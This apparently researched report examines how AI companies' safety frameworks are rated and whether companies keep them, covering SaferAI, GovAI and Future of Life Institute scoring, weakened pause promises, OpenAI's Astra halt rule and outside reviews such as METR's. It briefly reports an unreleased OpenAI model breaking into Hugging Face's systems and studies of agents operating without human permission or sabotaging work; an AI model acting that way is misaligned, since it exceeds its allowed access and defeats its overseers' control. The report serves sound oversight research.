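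Each of the 65 criteria has a checklist of things a framework should contain. Under one criterion, the framework should clearly state the most risk the company will accept in each area, which for biological weapons could be a number of deaths. Raters choose from seven scores ranging from 0% for no mention to 100%, with 10% for a bare acknowledgement. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". The researchers weight the criteria by how important they judge each to be and group them into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score.

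The criterion on unknown risks is an example of how raters turn a framework's text into a score. To score well, a company has to commit to a process for finding kinds of risk that its framework does not already list, such as open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model without a fixed set of threats in mind. NVIDIA wrote that it may test for "emerging risks", while Amazon and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi, indicated that red-teaming might reveal new risks. The raters still found no explicit intention to look for unlisted risks in any of the twelve frameworks, and scored every company between 0% and 10%. To reach 25%, a company had to give at least some detail of how it planned to search.

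| Dimension | What the raters look for | Highest score | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks covered, search for new ones, scenarios of how harm could happen | 32% (OpenAI) | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Limits on acceptable risk, measurable thresholds and reasons for them | 28% (OpenAI) | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, deployment safeguards, proof that they work, monitoring | 41% (Anthropic) | 21% | 54% |
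| Risk governance | Who decides, internal oversight, audits, openness to outsiders | 49% (Anthropic) | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | | 34% (Anthropic) | 18% | 54% |

The last column describes an imaginary company that adopted the highest-scoring provision any of the twelve had written for each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median, so most companies could score much higher by copying one another. Copying would help most on governance and less on risk analysis, because even the best risk analysis provisions are weak.

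Cohere came last, with 8%. The low scores partly reflect the standard, which SaferAI describes as aspirational. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular fields of use rather than focusing only on catastrophes. This may also have lowered their scores.

The scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The company released a substantially different version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, so the study's figures are best read as a record of the 2025 frameworks.

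SaferAI's scale could mislead a casual reader because it describes a 75% score as one where "implementation appears thorough", although the raters read only what companies had promised. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a news report on an earlier set of scores, said that 100% meant a company had implemented its measures in an exemplary way, as if the raters had assessed its conduct.

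### GovAI's rubric

GovAI's rubric has seven criteria and 21 indicators that make them more concrete. Graders mark a framework on each criterion from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). They consider how far the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the company's effort matches the stakes.

The paper calls its first category effectiveness, but the definition it gives describes adequacy. The category has two criteria, credibility and robustness. For credibility, graders look for a logical chain from the company's tests and safeguards to lower risk, evidence for each link, and agreement among experts. For robustness, they look for safety margins, backup measures, stress tests and regular revision, in case some of the company's assumptions are wrong.

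The other five criteria, with 14 of the 21 indicators, cover adherence (whether the company has arrangements that make it likely to follow its framework) and assurance (whether outsiders can see enough to check). A grader who has only the document must rely on the company's description of these arrangements. The paper therefore suggests audits with access to confidential information and key staff as one way to apply the rubric. The cheaper options are a survey of outside researchers or a Delphi study, in which researchers give grades, discuss their reasons at a workshop and may then revise their grades.

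The paper lists several limits. The criteria do not specify which commitments a company should make, so a company with a poor grade may not know what to fix. Many criteria are hard to measure objectively, and few people may have the expertise to judge them credibly. The list is probably incomplete, the six grades may be hard to tell apart, and all the criteria count equally although they are unlikely to be equally important.

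SaferAI avoids some of these problems. Its raters can check fairly easily whether a company has defined a threshold, but they may give credit for one that is set too high to catch a dangerous model in time. A grader using *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* would want evidence that the threshold is set at the right level. That evidence often does not exist yet, as the paper acknowledges, so the grade would depend more on the grader's opinion.

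### The Future of Life Institute's index

The July 2026 edition of the index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, news reports and tests of AI models. It also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered it, and the other four did not.

Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades. Anthropic received a C+ overall, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

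Small differences between these grades mean little. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, raised OpenAI from a C to a C+, but the company's score had risen only from 2.28 in July to 2.31, on a scale where an A is worth 4. The institute had also added two indicators and a new reviewer since July. Because it keeps individual grades confidential, readers cannot see whether the reviewers broadly agreed or whether a C averages very different opinions.

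The index assesses both documents and conduct. The table sorts the 37 indicators by the main kind of evidence each requires, though a few, such as military use, require both.

| Main evidence | Examples | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Written policies and plans | Safety frameworks, strategy for existential risk, company structure, whistleblowing policy | 8 |
| Pledges, disclosures and public statements | Signing voluntary codes, publishing the standing instructions given to a model, answering the survey | 8 |
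| Conduct | Tests before release, monitoring of internal use, safety research, response to incidents, lobbying, treatment of whistleblowers | 17 |
| Measured behaviour of models | Four sets of safety benchmarks | 4 |

Nearly half of the indicators concern conduct, but the reviewers often had to rely on companies' own accounts. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. Lawsuits and journalism supply some independent evidence about incidents, and outside researchers run the benchmarks.

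Whistleblowing shows why it helps to look at documents and conduct separately. A rating based only on companies' policies would have missed the problems the reviewers found. They thought Meta's policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts public criticism, and for other cases of suppressing dissent. They also found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies.

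Even the grade for safety frameworks depends partly on things other than their text. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework but received a D- in that domain, partly for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. xAI, which has published a framework, received a D.

### The case for rating the text

Raters can read a public document without permission, and the company cannot choose which pages they see. SaferAI needed four researchers to score more than 100 pages of frameworks, whereas FATF takes up to 18 months to evaluate one country. SaferAI also published its reasoning for every score, with the relevant quotations, in more than 100,000 words. A company or a rival researcher can look up a score, read the passage behind it and dispute the score. FATF's critics cannot check the private drafts and discussions that shape a country's ratings.

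A text rating can apply the same criteria to every company and to each new version of a framework, so it can show which companies are improving. A company can also use it to see exactly what its framework is missing. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* adds that companies want to look responsible and may try to outdo one another if the grades are public and people trust them. Regulators, who may one day have to judge frameworks themselves, could learn from the practice.

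Perhaps the best argument for scoring frameworks by their text is that vague promises are hard to check later. Suppose a company promises "appropriate safeguards" before it releases a dangerous model. If something goes wrong, an auditor, journalist or court will struggle to show that it broke its word. If the company had instead promised that outside testers would attack the safeguards for four weeks and report before release, they could check the dates of the testing, the report and the release. Raters who penalise vague wording therefore help whoever later examines the company's conduct. This matters more now that California can fine a company for breaking its own framework.

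A low score can also be informative because writing a promise is much easier than keeping it. It is therefore worrying when a company does not even claim to look for new kinds of risk. The company may be doing more than it has written down, but SaferAI chose to score practices that it thinks companies should document publicly.

The anti-money-laundering evidence also gives some support to rating frameworks by their text. A few extra laws seemed to make little difference to a country's results, but only among countries that already had most of the required laws. AI companies are far from that point, with a median score of 18% and many frameworks still lacking basic elements. Differences between their frameworks may therefore matter more than whether a country has 36 or 39 satisfactory laws.

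### Raising a score by editing

A company could raise its SaferAI score without changing anything it does. NVIDIA, for example, could replace its statement that it "may" test for emerging risks with a detailed promise to search for them before every major release. Its score on that criterion would rise on the day it published the new text, before anyone had run a test.

Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance and Anthropic 49%. If Google DeepMind wrote governance provisions as good as Anthropic's, its overall score would rise from 20% to about 30%, moving it from fifth place to third. Its score would be the same whether or not it then appointed the people and held the reviews it had promised.

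G42's result hints at how much it helps to know the criteria. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, as the study discloses, and G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It even beat OpenAI on governance. G42 may simply have taken good advice, and it is reasonable for a risk management organisation to help a company write a better framework. But SaferAI was partly scoring its own work, and the framework should have been scored by someone who had no part in drafting it.

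Editing has less effect on the Future of Life Institute's overall grade, because the framework domain makes up only a sixth of it. If the reviewers raised Google DeepMind's framework from a C to a B and changed nothing else, the company's overall score would rise from 2.01 to about 2.18, still a C. But companies can also improve other parts of the grade by publishing documents. The institute lists ways to improve scores "with relatively modest effort", and several consist of publishing a framework or a whistleblowing policy. Others would require real changes, such as testing models before wide use inside the company.

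Editing a safety framework can still be useful because it gives staff something to cite in an argument with management and gives outsiders a promise to check. But raters may reward the new text without anyone checking whether the company follows it. A company can get credit for new text sooner than for better results, as a government can after a FATF evaluation, so it has a reason to revise its documents first.

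### Whether the ratings agree

Five companies have both a SaferAI score and a published framework that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded.

| Company | SaferAI, framework text | Institute, framework domain, December 2025 | Institute, framework domain, July 2026 | Institute, overall, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- | D+ |
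| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D | F |

The two raters agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead and that xAI trails. They disagree about Meta and Google DeepMind, which are one point apart on SaferAI's scale. Another rater, AI Lab Watch, put them much further apart, at 20% for Google DeepMind and 5% for Meta. Stelling and colleagues explain that they looked only at explicit commitments, whereas the others also counted factors such as safety research. Meta described in more detail how its models could cause harm and how it would monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind relied more on discretionary wording.

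This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The institute's framework domain uses SaferAI's indicators, and SaferAI gave the institute's reviewers the evidence behind its own ratings. The reviewers did the grading themselves, but they may have missed anything SaferAI overlooked. The comparison also leaves out the seven companies that only SaferAI scored, including Microsoft and Amazon.

The two assessments can differ more on individual subjects. SaferAI gave xAI 16% for governance, slightly more than Meta or Google DeepMind. The institute's reviewers found that xAI had no defined decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body, which made its thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI has updated its framework since SaferAI's study, so the raters may have read different versions. They may also have disagreed about how much a few written provisions are worth when nobody has clear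 authority to act on them.

The ranking of companies is more reliable than the size of any score. The same Anthropic policy could get 34% from a rater that compares the text with an aspirational standard and a C+ from one that averages several experts' opinions. A reader might take the 34% for a disaster and the C+ for a modest pass.

### Detail and caution

A company that promised, in a single sentence, not to train any model more capable than today's until a government approved it would score close to zero on most of SaferAI's criteria, because its promise wouldn't cover them. A company that published 40 pages of thresholds could get the highest score, even if a model would be dangerous long before it reached any of them. SaferAI's researchers accept this limit, and say that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

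The cautious company would score better under GovAI's rubric. The paper notes that the ideal framework might lean towards not training frontier models until developers can formally verify that they are safe. A grader could therefore give a short, strict promise a high mark for credibility, but the company would still need to show how outsiders could check whether it was keeping that promise.

Anthropic's grades suggest that the problem occurs in practice. The institute raised its grade for the company's framework from a C+ in December to a B- in July, although Anthropic had in the meantime weakened its promise to pause development. One reviewer thought this change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The reviewers considered the new framework the most detailed they read, and gave it credit for outside reviews of the company's risk reports. Someone who values those reviews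 more than the old promise could reasonably give a higher grade. The change in the panel may also have affected the grade. But a reader who saw only the grades would conclude that Anthropic had strengthened its commitments, and would not know that it had weakened the most demanding one.

Raters could reduce this problem by giving separate scores to a company's description of its procedures and to the few promises that limit what it may do, such as the conditions for halting development. They could also report when a company removes or loosens one of those promises, regardless of how its total score changes.

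### The raters' own positions

The Future of Life Institute does not claim to be neutral, and it hopes the index will put "reputational pressure" on companies to meet higher standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and controllable. A company that tests its models with great care could therefore lose credit because it thinks such a ban is unwise.

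These views probably lower the grades more than they change the companies' ranking. A reviewer who thinks nobody has a credible plan for controlling superintelligence will mark every company down, and no company got more than a D+ in the existential safety domain. Readers who think the danger is smaller can still use the ranking, but they have less reason to accept that a C is a poor result. The institute could help by publishing the spread of grades or inviting some reviewers who are less worried about these risks.

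Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was already affecting discussions inside companies, and took responses from more than half of them as a sign that they care. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Answering a survey is also weak evidence of safer behaviour, and xAI, which had answered for earlier editions, did not answer this time.

Mistral, which came last, objects that the index penalises open models. It lets others download its models' weights, and argues that its business customers can then decide how to adapt the models and which safety controls to build in. Mistral also considers it a risk that a handful of companies decide in private what is safe for everyone, and sees open models that anyone can examine as a check on that power.

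Part of this is fair. One indicator covers protection against fine-tuning, the further training that can strip out a model's safeguards. Developers have little control over fine-tuning once people have their own copies of the model. Poor benchmark results may also count for less if customers are expected to add their own filters. The institute itself lists concentration of power among the harms its measures do not capture well.

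A company that releases open models can still write a safety framework, and Mistral agreed at Seoul to publish one. A framework arguably matters more for an open model, because the developer cannot recall the model after release. Customers' own controls also do not help if someone downloads the model to misuse it. A fair rating of an open developer would give less weight to safeguards that depend on controlling access, and more to the developer's tests before release and the results that would lead it to withhold a model.

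## Public records of whether AI companies follow their frameworks

Rating a framework's text does not show whether the company follows it, and Homewood and colleagues note that this is often unclear. Outsiders can still check some promises using public records. Companies publish system cards, which describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards, and they date their releases, announcements and policy versions. These records are most useful for checking promises to publish something by a certain time, and are little help with promises that staff carry out in private, such as restricting who can copy a model's weights.

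### Scorecards of public promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models, securing them and labelling AI-generated images. These commitments are broader than safety frameworks, but outsiders face similar problems in checking them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company on evidence up to the end of 2024. A company earned a point for an indicator only if its own public documents were enough to show that it had met that part of the commitment. Leaks, news reports and outside analysis did not count.

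Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, compared with the roughly 50% expected from random guessing, since about half of the final answers were yes. They disagreed largely because the commitments were vaguely worded and the documentation was uneven, and they settled those cases in discussion with their colleagues.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points and Apple last with four. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 23%, but only 17% fits the company scores it describes.) A zero does not prove poor security, because companies have good reasons to keep the details private, and some of the 11 hardly develop models at all. But Anthropic was the only company to disclose that it had a programme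 for detecting insider threats, so companies can publish something on the subject without revealing details that would help attackers.

High scores can also be misleading. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated content, many because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Meta's partnerships with child-protection groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also acted against the commitment, and they could not tell whether the promises had led companies to change anything. The 53% is therefore the share of indicators with public evidence of suitable action, which may be higher or lower than the share of promises kept.

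The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by February 2025 is much easier to check, because a company cannot publish a document in secret. If no framework can be found, that is good evidence that the company broke its promise. In February 2025 The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that applied a stricter standard than publication alone, reported that most of the original 16 signatories had not met every part of what they had agreed, including Mistral, Meta and xAI. By November, when there were 20 signatories, eight had still published no framework, including all three Chinese ones, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute still found none from Mistral or from Z.ai, which had signed under its earlier name, Zhipu.

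### A promise kept and four admitted lapses

When Anthropic launched its model Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. These reports assess the danger that a model might pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic (2026) published one for Claude Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. The promise plainly covered that model and anyone can read the report, so the public record shows that Anthropic kept its word on that occasion. It does not show that the report's reasoning is right, and the public version may leave out material from the internal one.

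Anthropic is also the source of some of the clearest evidence of lapses. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and listed four ways in which it had fallen short:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities.
- It replaced the specified tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which the policy could be read as requiring.
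- Its tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety margin it had promised.

Anthropic judged that each lapse posed minimal risk, and outsiders would have struggled to find most of them. It then extended the testing interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The tests that were three days late would have been almost three months early under the new rule. The longer interval may well produce better tests, but the change also shows how easily a company can return to compliance by changing the rule it broke.

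### Changing the promise to pause

An AI company can also avoid breaking its framework by rewriting it. The Seoul commitments, as reproduced by AGORA, allow signatories to change their approaches if they explain the changes publicly and give reasons.

The institute's reviewers concluded in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. Axios reported that the reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". The four cases differ more than that phrase implies.

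**Anthropic.** The company's 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. According to GovAI, Anthropic could at first loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, but from October 2024 it could also do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.

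Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests often could not determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had been slow to act on safety, and the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic also argued in the policy itself that it would lose its ability to do safety research if it stopped while others carried on.

Much of the argument that followed was about how firm the old promise had been. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that readers could easily have thought the company was binding itself. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that Anthropic had clearly presented the old policy as unconditional.

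GovAI's researchers had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and prefer an honest retreat to a promise the company would not keep. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, likewise thought it better to drop a commitment openly than to break it silently. That is a fair defence of Anthropic's candour, but the promise had made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards, and candour does not replace that effect.

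Version 3.0 also changed a rule that was close to taking effect. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to write a detailed case that it had controlled the risks once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but said that ruling it out with confidence was increasingly difficult. Two weeks later, version 3.0 raised the threshold to a model that could double the pace of AI progress. It also dropped the duty to write the case, so a later model could cross the old threshold without triggering that duty. Anthropic's new Risk Reports may cover some of the same ground, and the timing alone does not show that the company made the change to escape the duty.

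**OpenAI.** OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described itself as a "living document". According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI said at the time that it would not release a model posing more than a "medium" risk. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this limit with High and Critical thresholds, which allow a release once safeguards are sufficient. The two rules are not exactly comparable, because under the newer one OpenAI grades a model's capabilities and judges its safeguards separately.

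The 2025 version also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI says the rival's release would already have increased the danger and limited how much its own safeguards could help. The duty to announce is valuable because outsiders otherwise could not know that the company had used the exception.

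Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* said "we will stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and Meta could not reduce the risk. The corresponding sentence in the second version, *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, commits Meta only to a set of measures listed in a table. The threshold, however, should now cover more models, because the test changed from whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario to whether it would "substantially contribute" to one. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which announced the new version on 8 April, calls for an approach to safety that grows with the technology. That is a reason to update a framework, but it does not explain why the promise to stop became less explicit.

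The institute's reviewers found that **Google DeepMind** had "effectively voided" the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework. Their summary omits the old and new wording and the company's reason, so this is the least well documented of the four changes.

Outsiders can partly check a reason based on better knowledge of the risk. If Anthropic says its tests cannot show whether a model is dangerous, other researchers can examine the tests and say whether they agree. A reason based on rivals is harder to check because it depends on a forecast of what would happen if one company stopped, and every company can point to the others. The reviewers feared a race to the bottom. GovAI's researchers think the underlying problem is real, but point out that a company with this view should push harder for regulation that binds everyone.

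An assessor should therefore judge a company's conduct against the version of its framework in force when it acted. When a company loosens a rule, the assessor should also record how close its models were to triggering that rule at the time. Anthropic put four versions into effect between February and May 2026, but it makes this work fairly easy by keeping its old versions online, many with the changes marked.

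### OpenAI's Astra and the rule to halt development

OpenAI's 2025 framework still contained a strong promise about models with Critical capability. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help. The promise was first tested in August 2026, with a model called Astra. The table draws on the framework and four OpenAI statements from 2026: *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, *Path to Astra* and *Safety overview*.

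| What the framework required | What OpenAI published | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Halt further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified the safeguards and security standards for that level | 7 August: it could not rule out Critical and was pausing Astra work that did not meet stricter controls. 18 August: some training and tests met the new requirements, but many other activities were still paused | When OpenAI settled on its standards for Critical, and which Astra work went on before then |
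| Sufficient safeguards during development | 7 and 18 August: isolated test environments and monitoring of Astra whenever it used tools. 28 August: restart of a large training run for future versions | Whether the controls covered all Astra work from the day they were needed |
| No firm duty, but OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | 18 August: it would revise the framework. 1 September: Astra met the Critical threshold under the existing one | When Astra first reached that level |
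| Sufficient safeguards before release | 1 September: OpenAI believed that its safeguards were sufficient. 3 September: release | Whether they really are sufficient |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on how one reads it. Read strictly, the promise required OpenAI to stop all development of Astra on 7 August unless the standards for Critical already existed, and some work continued. Read more loosely, it applied only once OpenAI had confirmed that Astra was Critical, and OpenAI had defined new requirements by 1 September. The framework did not require OpenAI to publish its standards or the date it adopted them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it kept the promise.

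OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks that summer, but this is poor evidence that it followed the halt rule, because the pause came after a separate incident. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's response to its doubts about Astra is stronger evidence. It announced the doubts within a day, held back work that did not meet the new controls, and accepted delays. The threshold seems to have influenced the company, although the "halt" was only a partial pause in practice.

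The last row of the table shows a different problem. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI decides what is sufficient, so the company can keep this promise by its own standard while being wrong about the danger. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI is now rewriting the framework. A new version could define "halt" for future cases, but it would not change which version applied to Astra that August.

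### Vague wording and silence

An earlier dispute was almost entirely about the wording of OpenAI's framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) when a model at that level is used on a large scale inside the company. The Midas Project said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this reading of the framework but called its own wording "ambiguous".

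Both sides had some support in the text. The framework lists the safeguards as required at the High level, with no further condition. The description of the risk beside that list, however, mentions cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI held that high cyber capability alone did not trigger the requirement. The Midas Project's reading seems more natural, since a reader would expect the conditions for a safeguard to be stated next to it. But OpenAI had published its clarification in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a model the rule might have covered.

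The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* treats this as evading the rules, part of a pattern in which companies don't keep commitments that conflict with a release. The group looks for violations, so its list can't be used to estimate how often companies keep their promises, but its reading of this clause should still be judged on its merits. After the Hugging Face incident, some experts again doubted that OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, according to Fortune (2026).

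Even if everyone had agreed on the wording, outsiders would still have needed to know when staff began using the model on a large scale and which protections were running at the time to settle the dispute. Stelling and colleagues found that other companies' frameworks also contain commitments too vague to check.

A company's silence is just as hard to interpret when it has promised to do something rather than publish something. The company may have skipped a test, run it and kept the results private, or run it and failed to mention it. Wang and colleagues scored silence as zero, which resembles FATF's burden of proof. But a country can show FATF's assessors confidential evidence, which a company can't do with researchers who read only public documents.

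Ignoring silence would create the opposite problem, because companies that disclose awkward facts would look worse than those that disclose nothing. In the institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing of its models related to their use inside the company. It said the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the reviewers told it to assess the risks of internal use earlier. The other companies gave the reviewers no such admission to criticise. A scorecard could reduce this unfairness by marking each promise as kept, broken or impossible to tell, and counting the last group separately. In the White House study, that would split up the zeros, which make up nearly half of all scores.

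## Inspections inside AI companies

Someone with access to a company's internal records could check many of the promises that outsiders can't assess. Deployment and monitoring logs, for example, could supply the missing facts in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Homewood and colleagues worked out how outside reviewers could do such a review. Published reviews of whether companies keep their promises are hard to find, but since 2025 METR and other groups have examined related questions inside several AI companies, on widely varying terms.

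### How a review of adherence would work

Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds of firm that could carry out the reviews and find that none has all the necessary skills. The four largest accounting firms are experienced in compliance reviews and in handling confidential information, but they know little about frontier AI. METR and Apollo Research, which both evaluate AI models, know frontier AI but had no experience of compliance reviews when the paper appeared in 2025. For a more ambitious review, they suggest that an accounting firm take the lead and subcontract a specialist.

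The paper deals with voluntary reviews, so the company would choose the reviewer and usually pay the fees. A reviewer who hopes to be rehired has a reason to be lenient, especially if the company provides much of their income. FATF avoids this problem by appointing the assessors itself.

The reviewer could draw on four kinds of information.

| Kind | Examples | What the reviewer can learn |
|---|---|---|
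| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, published documents, interviews with executives | How the company intends to govern safety |
| Procedural | Written procedures, internal reports, approval emails | Whether a process exists and what happened in particular cases |
| Operational | Staff interviews, team messages, attending meetings, following a task from start to finish | Whether people follow the process in their daily work |
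| Technical | Test results, system logs, monitoring tools, the reviewer's own tests | Whether the systems behave as staff and documents describe |

Sources lower in the table are generally better evidence but also more sensitive. Homewood and colleagues cite research that counted 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A company can reduce this risk by having reviewers read documents on its premises and logging which files they open.

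After the review, the company could keep it secret, announce only that it took place, or publish a summary or a detailed report. Homewood and colleagues suggest that the reviewer write any summary, to reduce bias. The company could also decide in advance whether a bad result would delay a model's release, since otherwise the review might have no practical consequences.

The timing of a review affects what the reviewer sees. If reviews are annual, outsiders know when to expect the next one, but staff know too and may behave better as it approaches. Holding reviews before major releases would make this an advantage, because good behaviour matters most then. Companies are likely to resist this, since a slow review could delay the release. A company that can call for a review whenever it likes may wait until it expects to do well.

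The paper combines these choices into three packages. In the least demanding one, an accounting firm looks only at structural information, and the company announces that a review took place but doesn't have to publish the result or delay any work. Homewood and colleagues think leading companies could manage at least this much for a first review. Outsiders would learn very little about adherence from it, though the company could make a reassuring announcement. In the most demanding package, a team that includes technical experts uses all four kinds of information every year, the company publishes a summary, and failures in key areas delay some of its work.

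### Turning a sentence into controls

Homewood and colleagues suggest making vague promises testable by translating them into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as in place or missing. For instance, if a company promises to keep its safety case (its argument that a model is safe enough) accurate after release, one control might require a quarterly review of how the model could cause harm. The reviewer would then test a random selection of controls.

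Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains a promise that could be tested in this way. Anthropic undertakes to publish a risk analysis "within 30 days of determining" that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The promise covers the risk that a model sabotages important work and the risk that it automates research. It could become these three controls:

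| Control | Evidence the reviewer would need |
|---|---|
| Before staff start using a new model, a named person records a dated judgement on whether it poses significantly greater risks | A list of models taken from deployment logs, matched against the written judgements |
| Staff repeat the judgement when tests reveal new abilities or the company gives the model more freedom | Dated test results, records of the model's permissions, and interviews with the people who ran the tests |
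| The company publishes its analysis within 30 days of concluding that the risks are significantly greater | The dated judgement, the published analysis, and internal messages that show whether staff had reached that conclusion earlier |

Only the third control restates the promise. The first two are needed because the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes its determination, so a company that never made one would never miss the deadline. Outsiders can see when an analysis appears but not when the 30 days began. They had much the same problem with OpenAI's Astra.

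Anthropic could fairly object that the first two controls ask for more than it promised. The company and the reviewer should therefore agree on the controls beforehand and publish them, so that readers can judge whether they are too easy or go beyond the policy. Even good controls would not show that the threshold is set correctly, because a reviewer who checks adherence has to take the threshold as given.

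### Promised reviews and published ones

By 2025, Anthropic and G42 had both committed to commissioning outside reviews of whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a review about once a year, which covers its "main procedural commitments" but "not substantive outcomes". It does not promise to publish the results.

Neither company seems to have published such a review by early December 2026, though either could have commissioned one privately. AIWI, a group concerned with whistleblowing at AI companies, mentions an "RSP review with METR" in which Anthropic informally shared information about how staff used its whistleblowing system. This suggests that METR has looked at some of Anthropic's procedures, but doesn't establish that it carried out the promised review.

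METR's published work at Anthropic has mostly concerned risk. Its first such report, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined Anthropic's argument that two of its models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by sabotaging work. METR (2026) then reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* considered whether the same model might cause a catastrophe by automating research.

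METR has also worked with other companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI.

| Work | Access the reviewers had |
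|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report | Drafts with and without redactions |
| Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 | The unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions |
| Anthropic's case on automated research | An internal review, the questions in a staff survey, and some results from internal monitoring |
| AI agents at four companies | Each company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information on how the company used and monitored them |
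| The Hugging Face incident | Six days at OpenAI for two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation |

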